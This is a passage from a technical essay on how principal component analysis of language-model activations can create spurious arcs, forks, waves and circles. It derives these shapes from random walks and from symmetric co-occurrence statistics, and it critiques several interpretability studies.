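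Grammar showed the opposite tendency in most models. Acharya and colleagues trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from either the top or the bottom 10% of directions, ranked by the same variance. On English text, the top directions gave higher accuracy in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. The bottom directions did better in the two Qwen 2.5 models, by 1.9 points in the 3B model and 1.4 in the 7B model. All these gaps are small compared with the accuracy lost by using only 10% of the directions. Classifiers that used every direction reached 78% to 86%, while no group exceeded about 64%.

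When the researchers added parts of concept directions to the activations, the high-variance part disrupted predictions of ordinary text more than the low-variance part did in Gemma 2 2B and two Llama models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by 383% with the high-variance part and 223% with the low-variance part. Qwen 2.5 3B was again an exception, and Mistral 7B did not show this pattern either.

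The cause of the reversal is unclear. Qwen3 4B has the same vocabulary size as the Qwen 2.5 models but followed the majority on English text. On Chinese text, the bottom directions were ahead in both Qwen3 4B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The location of grammatical information therefore depends on both the model and the prompt language.

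## Why random paths look like arcs and diverging branches

PCA can hide real differences, but it can also produce shapes that have little to do with the path a model's activations take. The most common is a smooth arc, which appears when a researcher fits PCA to an ordered path, such as one prompt's activations at successive layers, even if every step goes in a random direction.

### A path that takes every step along a new axis

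A random walk adds an independent random step each time, so $x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$. Since random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular and equally long, the walk behaves like a path that takes each step along a new axis. The smallest useful example has three steps of length 1, and PCA gives these scores:

| Point | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.85 | 0.35 |
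| (1, 0, 0) | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| (1, 1, 0) | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| (1, 1, 1) | −0.85 | 0.35 |

PC1 explains 68% of the variance and PC2 another 20%. The PC1 score falls steadily, while the PC2 score drops and then returns to its starting value. Each step takes the path further from its start in the full space, but on a plot the four points form an arc, as if the path had turned back halfway.

For a path of $n$ points, the $n \times n$ matrix of inner products between the points is easier to start from than the covariance matrix. Once the points are centred, the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, apart from a constant factor. Multiplying an eigenvector of the inner-product matrix by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the scores of all $n$ points on one component.

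Number the points from 0 to $n-1$ and put the first at the origin. The steps are perpendicular and have length 1, so the inner product of two points is the number of steps they have in common:

$$x_s \cdot x_t = \min(s,t).$$

Centring turns this into a messier matrix $K$, but the inverse of $K$ (strictly a pseudo-inverse, since centring removes one dimension) is simple:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & & \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & \\ & \ddots & \ddots & \ddots \\ & & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

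Away from the two ends, an eigenvector $v$ of $L$ with eigenvalue $m$ has to satisfy

$$2v_t - v_{t-1} - v_{t+1} = m\,v_t.$$

A cosine does this. If $v_t = \cos(\theta(t+\tfrac12))$, its two neighbours add up to $2\cos\theta\, v_t$, so $m = 2 - 2\cos\theta$. The first and last rows of $L$ allow only the angles $\theta = \pi k/n$ for whole numbers $k$. The matrices $K$ and $L$ have the same eigenvectors and reciprocal eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues of $K$ are

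$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2-2\cos(\pi k/n)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The approximation holds when $k$ is small compared with $n$. Since $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the share of variance on component $k$ approaches

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2},$$

which is 61% for PC1, 15% for PC2 and 7% for PC3.

Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, gave the matrix $L$ and its eigenvalues. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the same shares for long walks and worked out the shape of the projected path. The printed formulas need checking before reuse. Moore and Ahmed's shares for finite walks are too small by a factor of 3. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's total variance is for a walk without centring, but they reach the right result because they require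 the shares to add up to 1. Both papers also give the first two components' share of the variance as 80%, but the formula gives 76%.

Each component's scores follow a cosine of a different frequency, so plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve. Let $u$ be the fraction of the path completed. PC1 follows $\cos(\pi u)$ and PC2 follows $\cos(2\pi u) = 2\cos^2(\pi u) - 1$ at half the amplitude, so PC2 is a quadratic function of PC1 and the arc is a parabola. PC1 and PC3 give an S-shape. PC2 and PC3 give a curve that crosses itself, because the points one sixth and five sixths of the way along the path land in the same place, even though two thirds of the steps lie between them. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the curves closely matched the prediction.

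### What momentum, drift and a pull towards a centre change

The derivation assumes independent steps with an average of zero and a finite covariance. The steps must also spread over many more dimensions than there are steps, though not necessarily equally. With fewer dimensions, the curves become ragged, but the variance stays concentrated. In Moore and Ahmed's simulations, PC1's average share of the variance was close to 61% regardless of the number of dimensions or steps, but the share varied more from walk to walk when there were few dimensions.

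A constant drift increases the share of variance on PC1. Suppose each of 32 steps is a random vector of length 1 plus the same small vector of length 0.25. The drift adds up over the path while the random parts partly cancel, so the drift doubles the total variance and raises PC1's share to about 80%, even though the typical cosine between two steps is only about 0.06. A high share on PC1 is therefore weak evidence that a path's steps mostly point the same way.

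With momentum, each step of the walk keeps a fraction $\gamma$ of the previous step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that momentum doesn't change each component's share of the variance in a very long walk, but it puts even more of a shorter walk's variance on the first few components. The scores are still approximately cosines.

A pull towards a centre eventually breaks the pattern. The walk becomes $x_t = (1-\alpha)x_{t-1} + \xi_t$, and if it starts at the centre, it behaves like one without the pull for about $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps. It then wanders at a fixed distance from the centre, and its variance spreads more evenly over the components. In simulations of 1,000 steps, the curves were almost unchanged at $\alpha = 0.0001$ and unrecognisable at $\alpha = 0.1$. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the pull has little effect for about 50 steps, so on a path of 32 layers it would have to be a few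 percent per layer to matter much.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these predictions with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. They recorded the weights at 1,500 consecutive steps near the start, middle and end of training, and randomly projected them into 30,000 dimensions to make PCA feasible. The shares of variance generally matched those of a random walk, except that PC1's share was larger, as it would be for a random walk with drift. The curves from the middle of training looked almost like those of a random walk, with the ends of the parabola turned slightly outwards. The trained network still classified 71% of validation images correctly, so a process can make useful progress even if it resembles a random walk in a PCA plot.

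### From random steps to layers

The residual stream is a running sum of layer outputs, so a model with 32 layers gives a path of 33 points, counting the initial embedding. If the updates were random, PC1 would explain 60.9% of the variance, PC2 15.3% and PC3 6.8%, according to the exact formula. A plot of PC1 against PC2 would show a smooth arc and capture 76% of the variance. A researcher could easily describe PC1 as steady progress through the network and PC2 as a process that peaks in the middle layers.

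The derivation requires the updates to be perpendicular and equally long, but not random. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes what is particular to each one, but the average updates at different layers may still be nearly perpendicular to each other, so the arc can still appear.

Real updates differ in length, as the growth of activations with depth suggests, but this only stretches the arc. As long as the updates are perpendicular, whatever their lengths, the inverse of $K$ links only neighbouring layers, and each eigenvector of such a matrix changes direction a fixed number of times. PC1 scores move in one direction from the first layer to the last, PC2 scores turn exactly once and PC3 scores turn twice. Any model with perpendicular updates would therefore show one component rising and another peaking.

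The lengths do affect which layers determine the axes. In a path of $n$ points, an update of length $r$ between points $i$ and $i+1$ (counting from 1) adds

$$r^2\,\frac{i(n-i)}{n}$$

to the total squared distance from the mean. With 33 points, an update in the middle of the network counts 8.5 times as much as an equally long one at either end. The last update would have to be about 14 times as long as the others to supply half of the variance.

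Correlated updates are a more serious departure from a random path. If successive layers push in similar directions, as with momentum or drift, the path straightens and PC1 explains more of the variance. If later layers remove what earlier ones wrote, the path bends back on itself, and an arc on the plot may reflect a real return toward an earlier position. Researchers can measure how far the updates are from perpendicular directly in the full activation space, without projecting them.

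In *Spurious Factor Analysis*, Onatski and Wang (2021) studied large sets of economic series that wander without returning to a fixed level and have no common causes. A few principal components absorbed nearly all the variation, and both the plot of explained variance and the standard criteria for choosing the number of factors suggested a few common factors. They advise researchers always to run the analysis on the changes as well as on the levels. For a language model, the levels are the activations and the changes are the layer updates. With 32 perpendicular updates of equal length, PCA on the updates gives 31 equal components with 3.2% of the variance each, compared with 61% for PC1 of the activations. If a component also dominates the updates, accumulation over layers can't fully explain its dominance.

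### Two or three conditions in one basis

When two prompts end in the same token, their paths at that token often start at the same point, because both begin with the same embedding. (In GPT-2, the token's position must also match.) Suppose a researcher fits a single PCA to two such paths, one under the plain system prompt and one under the jester prompt, and that all the updates are independent, within and between the paths.

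PCA ignores the order of the rows, so the researcher could list the plain path backwards, from its last layer to the start, and then the jester path forwards. Together they form one random walk of double length, with the common start in the middle. Counting the start once or twice makes almost no difference. PC1 again explains about 61% of the variance and PC2 about 15%, and the two conditions form the two halves of one arc. They leave the same point, bend the same way on PC2 and move to opposite ends of PC1. Both components come from independent random steps in this example, although a reader could easily interpret PC2 as processing common to both prompts and PC1 as the growing difference between plain and jester.

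Real paths for the same question probably share much of their updates. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of each update's squared length that is the same under both prompts. The midpoint between the two paths and half the difference between them are then both random walks. The midpoint contributes eigenvalues proportional to $(1+\rho)/k^2$, and the difference contributes eigenvalues proportional to $4(1-\rho)/(2k-1)^2$, for $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ When $\rho$ is below 0.6, the difference is PC1. When $\rho$ is between 0.6 and about 0.9, the midpoint's movement through the layers is PC1 and the difference is PC2. With $\rho = 0.8$, PC1 and PC2 account for 46% and 20% of the variance, and the plot shows a fork whose two branches move together along PC1 and spread apart along PC2.

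With three conditions and independent updates, the branches can't be rearranged into a single line. Each condition's scores along its own branch follow $\sin(\pi u/2)$. Two directions separate the three branches from their common mean equally well, so PC1 and PC2 are tied at about 35% of the variance each. The branches form a star of straight lines from the centre, 120 degrees apart, and the tie makes the star's orientation in the plane arbitrary.

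| Conditions | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | Shape on PC1 and PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 61% | 15% | 7% | An arc |
| Two | 61% | 15% | 7% | Two halves of an arc |
| Three | 35% | 35% | 9% | Three straight arms at 120 degrees |
| Four | 24% | 24% | 24% | Four arms of a tetrahedron, flattened |

These are the shares for long paths with independent updates. Two independent walks do end up far apart, with a squared distance equal to their combined number of steps, but the direction in which they separate is specific to those two paths. Suppose the researcher asked a new question under the same two prompts, and its updates were independent of the old ones. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, only about 1/4,096 of the new gap's squared length would lie along the direction of the old gap. That share would be far larger if a system prompt consistently moved activations in one direction.

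The layer at which the paths split can also be informative. In the random version, the gap begins to open at the first layer. The paths that Yang and colleagues found under honest and lying instructions stayed close until around layer 9, which equally long independent updates would not produce.

### Waves from smooth data and from shifted data

Oscillating components can also arise without a random walk. Dyer and Kording's *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023) discusses Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which identified two other causes in neuroscience data. The data may be smooth over time or space, or the same signal may occur at slightly different times in different observations. Shinn's results also matter for language models, though one cause applies better than the other.

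Smoothness means that nearby points are similar, so the inner product of two points depends mainly on how far apart they are in the order. The matrix of inner products is therefore nearly constant along each diagonal. Multiplying a list of numbers by such a matrix works like a sliding average, and a sliding average of a wave is a wave of the same frequency. The eigenvectors are therefore approximately waves, as *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (hardmath123, 2020) explains. The post also applies this argument to random walks, but for a random walk the squared distances are constant along the diagonals, while the inner products grow as the walk gets longer.

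A researcher can create this smoothness by accident. Suppose the activations at 200 token positions were independent, and the researcher averaged them over a moving window of 20 tokens. PCA would show slow waves over the text even though the order of the tokens had no effect on the original activations. Each component would explain at most about 10% of the variance, much less than PC1 of a random walk, so the variance explained can help distinguish smoothing from a random walk.

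For shifts in time, Kobak and colleagues give a short derivation in an appendix to their paper on demixed PCA. Suppose every neuron $i$ follows the same signal $z(t)$ with its own strength $a_i$, but with a small time shift $\tau_i$. Then

$$y_i(t) = a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t).$$

Without the shifts, the activity of the whole population lies along a single direction $a$. The shifts add a second direction $b$, with entries $a_i\tau_i$, along which the activity follows the derivative of the signal. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, the covariance is approximately

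$$C \approx aa^\top\langle z^2\rangle + bb^\top\langle z'^2\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote averages over time. PCA therefore finds a second component from what is really one signal, and larger shifts add components that resemble higher derivatives. Kobak and colleagues suspect that this explains two of the decision components in their own monkey data, which looked like the first and second derivatives of the leading one. The neurons came from different recording sessions, so some misalignment was unavoidable. In a simulation for *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, six neurons with identical bell-shaped responses and random delays were enough to produce a horseshoe on the first two components.

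This second cause matters less in an ordinary PCA of language model activations. All the coordinates come from the same pass, so there are no recording sessions to misalign. If some coordinates respond a few tokens later than others, that delay is a property of the model. The artefact can still appear when each row is a whole time course, such as one prompt's score on some direction at 100 token positions. If the decisive word comes at position 40 in one prompt and 43 in another, the main component of the differences between prompts will look like the derivative of the average curve.

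Dyer and Kording stress that many different datasets can lead to similar components, so a result from dimensionality reduction is compatible with many explanations. Additional measurements can rule some of them out. For example, Moore and Ahmed used the average squared distance between points $s$ steps apart, which grows in proportion to $s$ for a high-dimensional random walk and to $s^2$ for a straight line.

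Moore and Ahmed applied this to the influenza strain H3N2, which earlier researchers had mapped in two dimensions according to how antibodies react to it. Simulated data from a 100-dimensional random walk also fitted a two-dimensional map well, and adding dimensions didn't improve the predictions. In the real data, the squared distances between yearly averages grew roughly in proportion to the number of years. They concluded that a random walk in fewer than ten dimensions was unlikely to have produced the real data. The same measurement works on layers, where growth between $s$ and $s^2$ would suggest momentum or drift.

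### Turning points that may be real

In the blog post *The purposeful drunkard*, Vaintrob describes being misled by random-walk curves. Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery were sampling a network's weights with a method that makes small noisy moves. Every large-scale measurement suggested that the sampler was unbiased, but their plot of the first two principal components showed a striking shape. They concluded that the sampler was drifting in hidden directions, and Vaintrob warned other researchers about it. Later, Vaintrob simulated random walks and got similar pictures. On the plot, a walk in 5 dimensions looked random, while walks in 100 and 500 dimensions looked directed.

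Vaintrob had also seen layer plots that people interpreted as showing two behaviours, one growing with depth and the other peaking before returning to its baseline. Perpendicular updates would produce both. But Vaintrob goes too far in saying that random-walk behaviour across layers means there is no pattern in how the layers process the data. Each perpendicular update could still add something useful, just as ResNet-50 was learning even though its path during training resembled a random walk.

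One commenter on the post argues that the turning points can still be meaningful. If a process develops in stages, PC1 tends to track how far it has developed, and the turn in PC2 tends to fall at the midpoint of that development, even when this is far from the midpoint in time. The commenter reported seeing this in a few systems, but had only a partial proof and advised treating the explanation with caution. Another commenter recalls, without being sure of the details, a talk in which the turn seemed to come when the model began to overfit.

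The commenter's idea gets some support when the perpendicular steps have unequal lengths. With equal steps, PC2 turns halfway along the path. If one update is much longer than the rest, PC1 separates the layers before it from those after it, and PC2 turns right next to that update. So a turn alone isn't evidence of a stage, but a turn at layer 24 of 32 does suggest that something unusual happened near there. The cause could still be uninteresting, such as one layer writing a massive activation. Measuring the updates would show directly whether one is unusually long.

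Some patterns are hard to get from a random walk or smooth data. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei and applied PCA to the vectors they had learned for each number of protons. The first two components showed periodic structure and a split between even and odd numbers. In PCA of smooth data or a random walk, slow waves come first. An alternation at every step is the fastest possible wave, so in a random walk of $n$ points it would appear in the last component, with only about $3/(2n^2)$ of the variance. The even-odd split is therefore good evidence of learned structure, but slower waves in the same plot could still have an ordinary cause, such as gradual similarity between neighbouring numbers.

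### A study of layer trajectories against the random walk

In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) followed 150 short prompts through GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. For most prompts, they averaged the activations over tokens at each layer, then studied the resulting paths. They claim that related prompts converge, that reasoning makes paths bend more, that the two meanings of an ambiguous word split apart, and that the layers fall into three phases.

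The plots do little to support these claims, and Pandey and colleagues say that none of their numbers depend on the plots. They fitted PCA to the layer-0 activations only and projected all later layers onto those axes. This avoids the arc, because the path didn't determine the axes. However, the projection keeps only directions in which the initial embeddings differ, so it doesn't guarantee that the plotted paths reflect distances in the original space, although Pandey and colleagues suggest it does. Prompts about animals start far apart and end close together on the plot, but this convergence could be an artifact of the projection.

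The main measurements use all the coordinates, so they can be compared directly with what equal, perpendicular updates would give.

| Measurement | Perpendicular updates | Pandey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mean angle between successive updates | 1.57 radians | 0.27–0.31 for changes of wording, 0.71–0.83 for reasoning |
| Cosine between adjacent layers | Rises steadily | 0.35–0.55, then 0.70–0.85, then 0.60–0.70 in GPT-2 |
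| Distance between categories minus distance within them | Zero | Peaks of 0.41–0.58 |
| Distance between two meanings of a word | Grows from the first layer | Grows about fivefold, starting later |

The angles between successive updates are the clearest departure from a random walk. They are well below a right angle (1.57 radians), so successive updates in these models point in quite similar directions. This rules out the simplest random walk, but a walk with momentum of 0.67 to 0.96 would produce the same angles, and fitting PCA to its path would also give a smooth arc. The difference between reasoning and changes of wording is more informative, because one walk with fixed momentum can't explain it. This difference nearly vanished in an untrained model. It is less clear whether it measures task difficulty, since the prompts also differ in their wording.

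Shuffling the category labels is a suitable control for the convergence result, and it brought the measure close to zero. Independent walks would leave prompts from the same category as far apart as prompts from different ones. But shuffling the order of the layers is a weak control for the other claims. Shuffling the points of a random walk also removes its smooth growth in distance, so a random walk would pass the same test.

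Two independent random walks from the same start would also move apart, so the growing distance between an ambiguous word's paths matters only in comparison with unambiguous words, whose paths hardly separated. However, the figure caption for this result describes the ratio as coming from "mock data". The text also places the start of the split in GPT-2 at both about layer 5 of 12 and 22% of the depth, which would be around layer 3. These numbers deserve little weight until someone repeats the measurement.

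The angles and cosines in GPT-2 have a similar problem. Seen from the origin, a path can sweep through at most 180 degrees plus the sum of its turns. For changes of wording, 11 turns of 0.31 radians allow 375 degrees, but even the highest cosines in the three reported ranges imply a sweep of more than 500 degrees. Either adjacent layers are much more similar for these prompts than the ranges suggest, or some of the numbers are wrong. The reasoning prompts pass this check because their turns allow about 670 degrees.

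## Why months form circles and years form rippled curves

The waves that PCA finds in smooth data also appear when the rows are positions on something like a calendar, number line or map, rather than steps in a process. In well-known plots of language model activations, the twelve months form a circle, and historical years form a long curve with extra bends, often called ripples.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace both shapes to how often words appear near each other in text. Their theory covers word embeddings, a simpler relative of language models in which every word has one fixed vector. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be their individual probabilities. The normalised co-occurrence is

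$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

The entry of $M$ for two words is zero if they appear together as often as chance would predict and positive if they appear together more often. Methods such as word2vec produce vectors whose inner products approximately reproduce $M$. As with the random walk, the inner products determine the PCA scores, so the months' plot can be computed from their 12 × 12 block of $M$.

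### Twelve months around a circle

Suppose that $M$ for two months depends only on the number of months $d$ between them, counted the short way around the year. December and January then have the same value as June and July. If $C(d)$ is that value, January's row of the matrix is

$$C(0),\,C(1),\,\ldots,\,C(5),\,C(6),\,C(5),\,\ldots,\,C(1).$$

February's row is the same list shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front, and each row through December shifts the list one place further.

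The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves. Take $v_m = \cos(\theta m)$ with $\theta = 2\pi k/12$, which completes $k$ cycles per year. Multiplying the matrix by $v$ gives, for month $m$,

$$\sum_{d=-5}^{6} C(|d|)\cos(\theta(m+d)) = \Big[\sum_{d=-5}^{6} C(|d|)\cos(\theta d)\Big]\cos(\theta m).$$

The two sides are equal because $\cos(\theta(m+d))$ expands into $\cos\theta m\cos\theta d - \sin\theta m\sin\theta d$. The sine terms for $d$ and $-d$ cancel, and the one for $d=6$ is zero. The bracket doesn't depend on $m$, so it is the eigenvalue. The same steps work for $\sin(\theta m)$ and give the same eigenvalue, so the components come in pairs of equal variance. Plotting the cosine against the sine for $k=1$ puts the months on a circle, 30 degrees apart.

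There are five such pairs, plus an unpaired wave that changes sign every month. Centring removes the constant wave, $k=0$, which leaves 11 components, the most that 12 centred points can have.

The yearly wave supplies PC1 and PC2 only if it has the largest eigenvalue, and this depends on how $C$ falls with distance. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decay fits the month data well. They place the year on a scale from −1 to 1, so one month is 1/6, and let similarity fall by a factor of $e$ over a width $\sigma$. They also add the contributions from going around the year more than once, since "January" near "April" could mean the previous January or the next one. For $L$ evenly spaced words, the amplitude of the wave with $k$ cycles is

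$$a_k = \sqrt{\frac{2}{L}\cdot\frac{1-q^2}{1-2q\cos(2\pi k/L)+q^2}}, \qquad q=e^{-2/(\sigma L)}.$$

The variance along each component is proportional to $a_k^2$. With $L=12$ and a width of three months ($\sigma = 0.5$), $q$ is 0.717 and the first three amplitudes are as follows.

| Cycles per year | Components | Amplitude | Variance on each component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PC1 and PC2 | 0.546 | 28% |
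| 2 | PC3 and PC4 | 0.319 | 10% |
| 3 | PC5 and PC6 | 0.231 | 5% |

The circle therefore accounts for 56% of the variance. A wider kernel increases this share, but under this formula it can't exceed 63%. In the full space, the other waves move the months out of the circle's plane. PC3, for example, rises and falls twice a year, which bends the circle into a saddle.

Because PC1 and PC2 explain equal variance, the circle's orientation is arbitrary. There is therefore little basis for labeling PC1 "summer versus winter", even when the circle is clear.

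### Years along an open curve

Historical years don't wrap around. The first and last years have neighbours on only one side, so the rows are no longer exact shifted copies and the waves have to adapt to the ends. With an exponential kernel and many evenly spaced years on a scale from −1 to 1, Karkada and colleagues show that the components alternate between $\sin(k_n x)$ and $\cos(k_n x)$ minus a constant. The frequencies satisfy

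$$\tan k = -\sigma k \ \text{ (sines)}, \qquad \tan k = \frac{k}{1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k^2}\ \text{ (cosines)},$$

and the variance along each component is proportional to $2\sigma/(1+\sigma^2k_n^2)$. The components no longer have equal partners, and their frequencies aren't whole multiples of each other. Any two of them still trace a Lissajous curve. PC1 and PC2 give an open loop, and the faster waves in later components add the ripples.

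For the years 1700 to 2020 and a width of 80 years ($\sigma=0.5$ again), the first three frequencies are 2.29, 3.47 and 5.09, and the components explain 35%, 20% and 11% of the variance. PC1 reaches its extremes around 1750 and 1970, then turns back towards the middle. The kernel treats every year alike, but a reader could easily mistake 1970 for a historical turning point.

If the width is much larger than the whole range of years, the exponential is almost a straight line. Squared distances then grow in proportion to the gap between years, and the curves become the same as those of a random walk.

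### Tests in Wikipedia embeddings and language models

Karkada and colleagues built embeddings for 25,000 words from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The months formed a circle, and the years formed the predicted Lissajous curves. The exponential kernel fitted the month data except for each month's similarity to itself. That mismatch adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it changes the shares of variance but not the waves or their order.

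They found the same shapes in activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, taken at the end of prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776". The theory predicted the frequencies and relative amplitudes well, but usually not the absolute amplitudes. They attribute this mismatch to the many negative eigenvalues of the real matrix, which the simple version of the theory leaves out.

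Several departures from the theory have identifiable causes. The year curves have kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that those years don't follow the general pattern. A kernel that depends only on distance can't produce these kinks, so they contain more information about history than the overall bend does. In Gemma, years that share their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar activations because each digit is a separate token. The month of May is out of place in the word embeddings because it shares a vector with the verb "may", so the researchers left it out of the fit. In the language model, May was also out of place when the prompt was just the month's name, but after a full sentence it moved into position over the layers.

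Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the month test on a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words and separated the month of May from the verb. The average co-occurrence at each distance predicted the values for individual month pairs with an $R^2$ of 0.87, so the assumption of shifted copies is close but not exact. The first four eigenvalues formed two approximate pairs. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the first circle and 66 degrees apart on the second, compared with 30 and 60 in theory. After alignment, the average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled.

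Storan and colleagues also extend the theory to other kinds of symmetry. In Bach's chorales, the co-occurrence of chords changes little when every chord moves up or down by the same interval, or when major and minor chords swap places in a suitable way. As the theory predicts, the embeddings of the 24 major and minor chords form two interleaved circles. For the names of celestial objects, the corresponding waves are spherical harmonics, the standard waves on the surface of a sphere. They found these waves in the activations of five of seven language models.

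### A circle without the month pairs

Embeddings can place the months in a circle even without information about which months writers tend to mention together. Karkada and colleagues describe removing this information as deleting every sentence that contains two months, but they actually set the month–month entries of $M$ to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance. This left the months' co-occurrence with other words unchanged. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order, and their inner products nearly matched the removed entries.

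Their explanation is that many other words have a season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that the probability of word $i$ at time of year $t$ is

$$P(i\mid t) = P(i)\,[1+g(t-t_i)],$$

where $t_i$ is the word's own season and $g$ is highest at zero. Averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of any two seasonal words depend only on the gap between their seasons. The full set of $N$ seasonal words therefore has a matrix of shifted copies too, and its leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to $N$. With thousands of such words, changing the 144 month–month entries hardly affects the leading eigenvectors.

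This argument depends on the embeddings having fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words. If the two numbers were equal, the embeddings' inner products could reproduce the zeros. With 1,000 dimensions, the embeddings retain mainly the strong patterns that many words share, so "ski" and "beach" help determine where December and August go.

In a smaller test, the twelve months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, while the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not put the months in order. The researchers selected the seasonal words by how closely their similarity to the months followed a yearly cycle, which weakens this evidence. The result for the whole vocabulary doesn't have this problem. However, both tests used word embeddings, so a language model trained without such sentences might behave differently.

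### Horseshoes, genetic maps and rainfall

These waves appeared in other fields long before language models. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed how 401 members of the US House of Representatives voted on 669 questions in 2005. They used multidimensional scaling, which maps points using a table of the distances between them and is equivalent to PCA for ordinary straight-line distances. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

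Diaconis and colleagues derive a horseshoe from politicians spaced evenly along a line, where the dissimilarity between two politicians at distance $d$ is $1-e^{-d}$. This is the open-scale calculation for years with $\sigma=2$ and gives the same frequencies. The first wave turns back slightly before the ends, so the most extreme politicians are not quite at the tips of the horseshoe. For the same reason, the horseshoe isn't exactly a parabola, unlike the arc of a long random walk.

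The horseshoe's bend is an artefact with no political meaning, but the order of members along it is a useful ranking. That order mostly agreed with outside ratings of how liberal each member was, and where the two differed, the map sometimes contained extra information. For example, two Republicans, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, had the same rating but were far apart on the map because they had taken the liberal side on different bills.

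In genetics, researchers mapped principal components across continents and interpreted the peaks and gradients as traces of ancient migrations. *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) offered another explanation. Genetic similarity that merely decreases with distance gives components that are sines and cosines, as the blog post *Sines of expansion* (2008) explains. Novembre and Stephens credit a colleague with noticing the link to Lissajous figures. The same patterns appear in greenish warblers, whose populations differ gradually with distance. The human migrations may still have happened, but the maps are poor evidence for them. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) later combined PCA with a model of spatial similarity to correct for the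 waves.

Climate researchers learned that the boundary of the study area can determine the components. *An illustrative introduction to the domain dependence of spatial principal component patterns* (Lehr and Hohenbrink, 2025) applies this lesson to hydrology, where few researchers had considered it. If similarity between measuring stations falls with distance in the same way everywhere, the first component is an average that gives most weight to the centre of the region, and the second is a gradient along the region's longest axis. If soil type changes from west to east, the second component would correlate strongly with it in a region that is long from west to east, but not in one that is long from north to south. Lehr and Hohenbrink recommend refitting PCA on parts of the region with different shapes to see whether the patterns change.

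For a language model, the set of words in the fit is the equivalent of a region. With only January to June, the theory gives an open arc instead of a circle. If the range of years ended in 1900 instead of 2020 and the width stayed at 80 years, the later extreme of PC1 would move from about 1970 to about 1875. Karkada and colleagues noticed that the curve looked much the same whichever start and end years they chose. Its turning points therefore fell in different years for different ranges, so they can't mark particular events.

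### Three claims about a plotted circle

A researcher who presents a circle of months may be claiming that similarity between months falls smoothly with distance around the year, that the activations lie on a closed curve in the full space, or that the model computes with that curve. The plot is good evidence for the smooth fall in similarity, incomplete evidence for the closed curve, and almost no evidence that the model computes with it.

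PCA doesn't use the names of the months, so if they appear in calendar order, the order must come from the activations. Ignoring rotations and mirror images, 12 points can be ordered around a circle in about 20 million ways, which practically rules out chance. Seven weekdays have only 360 possible orders, so someone who looked through all ten pairs of the first five components would find the correct order by chance roughly once in 36 attempts. The plot doesn't show exactly how similarity decays with distance in the calendar. On a perfect circle, the inner product of two months $d$ steps apart is proportional to $\cos(2\pi d/12)$, whatever their inner product $C(d)$ was in the full space. A table of the original inner products would show the decay directly.

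The claim that activations form a closed curve in the full space needs a more specific meaning, because any finite set of points can lie on a closed curve. It could mean that calendar neighbours are also neighbours in the full space. The plot can't establish this alone, because it omits part of every distance. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) checked this for weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. In the full activation space, the shortest closed route through the seven average activations visited the days in calendar order.

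A stronger claim is that positions between the words also have meaning, so the point halfway from Monday to Tuesday might represent Monday night. Gupta and colleagues found little support for this in Llama. They gave it sentences that combined a clock time with a weekday, and 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. Within the plane, clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

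Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either. As the wording of sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" became more balanced, the activation moved straight from one day's position towards the centre of the circle, rather than around the edge towards the other day. For days that were two apart in the week, the activation's distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius, while its angle to the nearest day stayed about the same.

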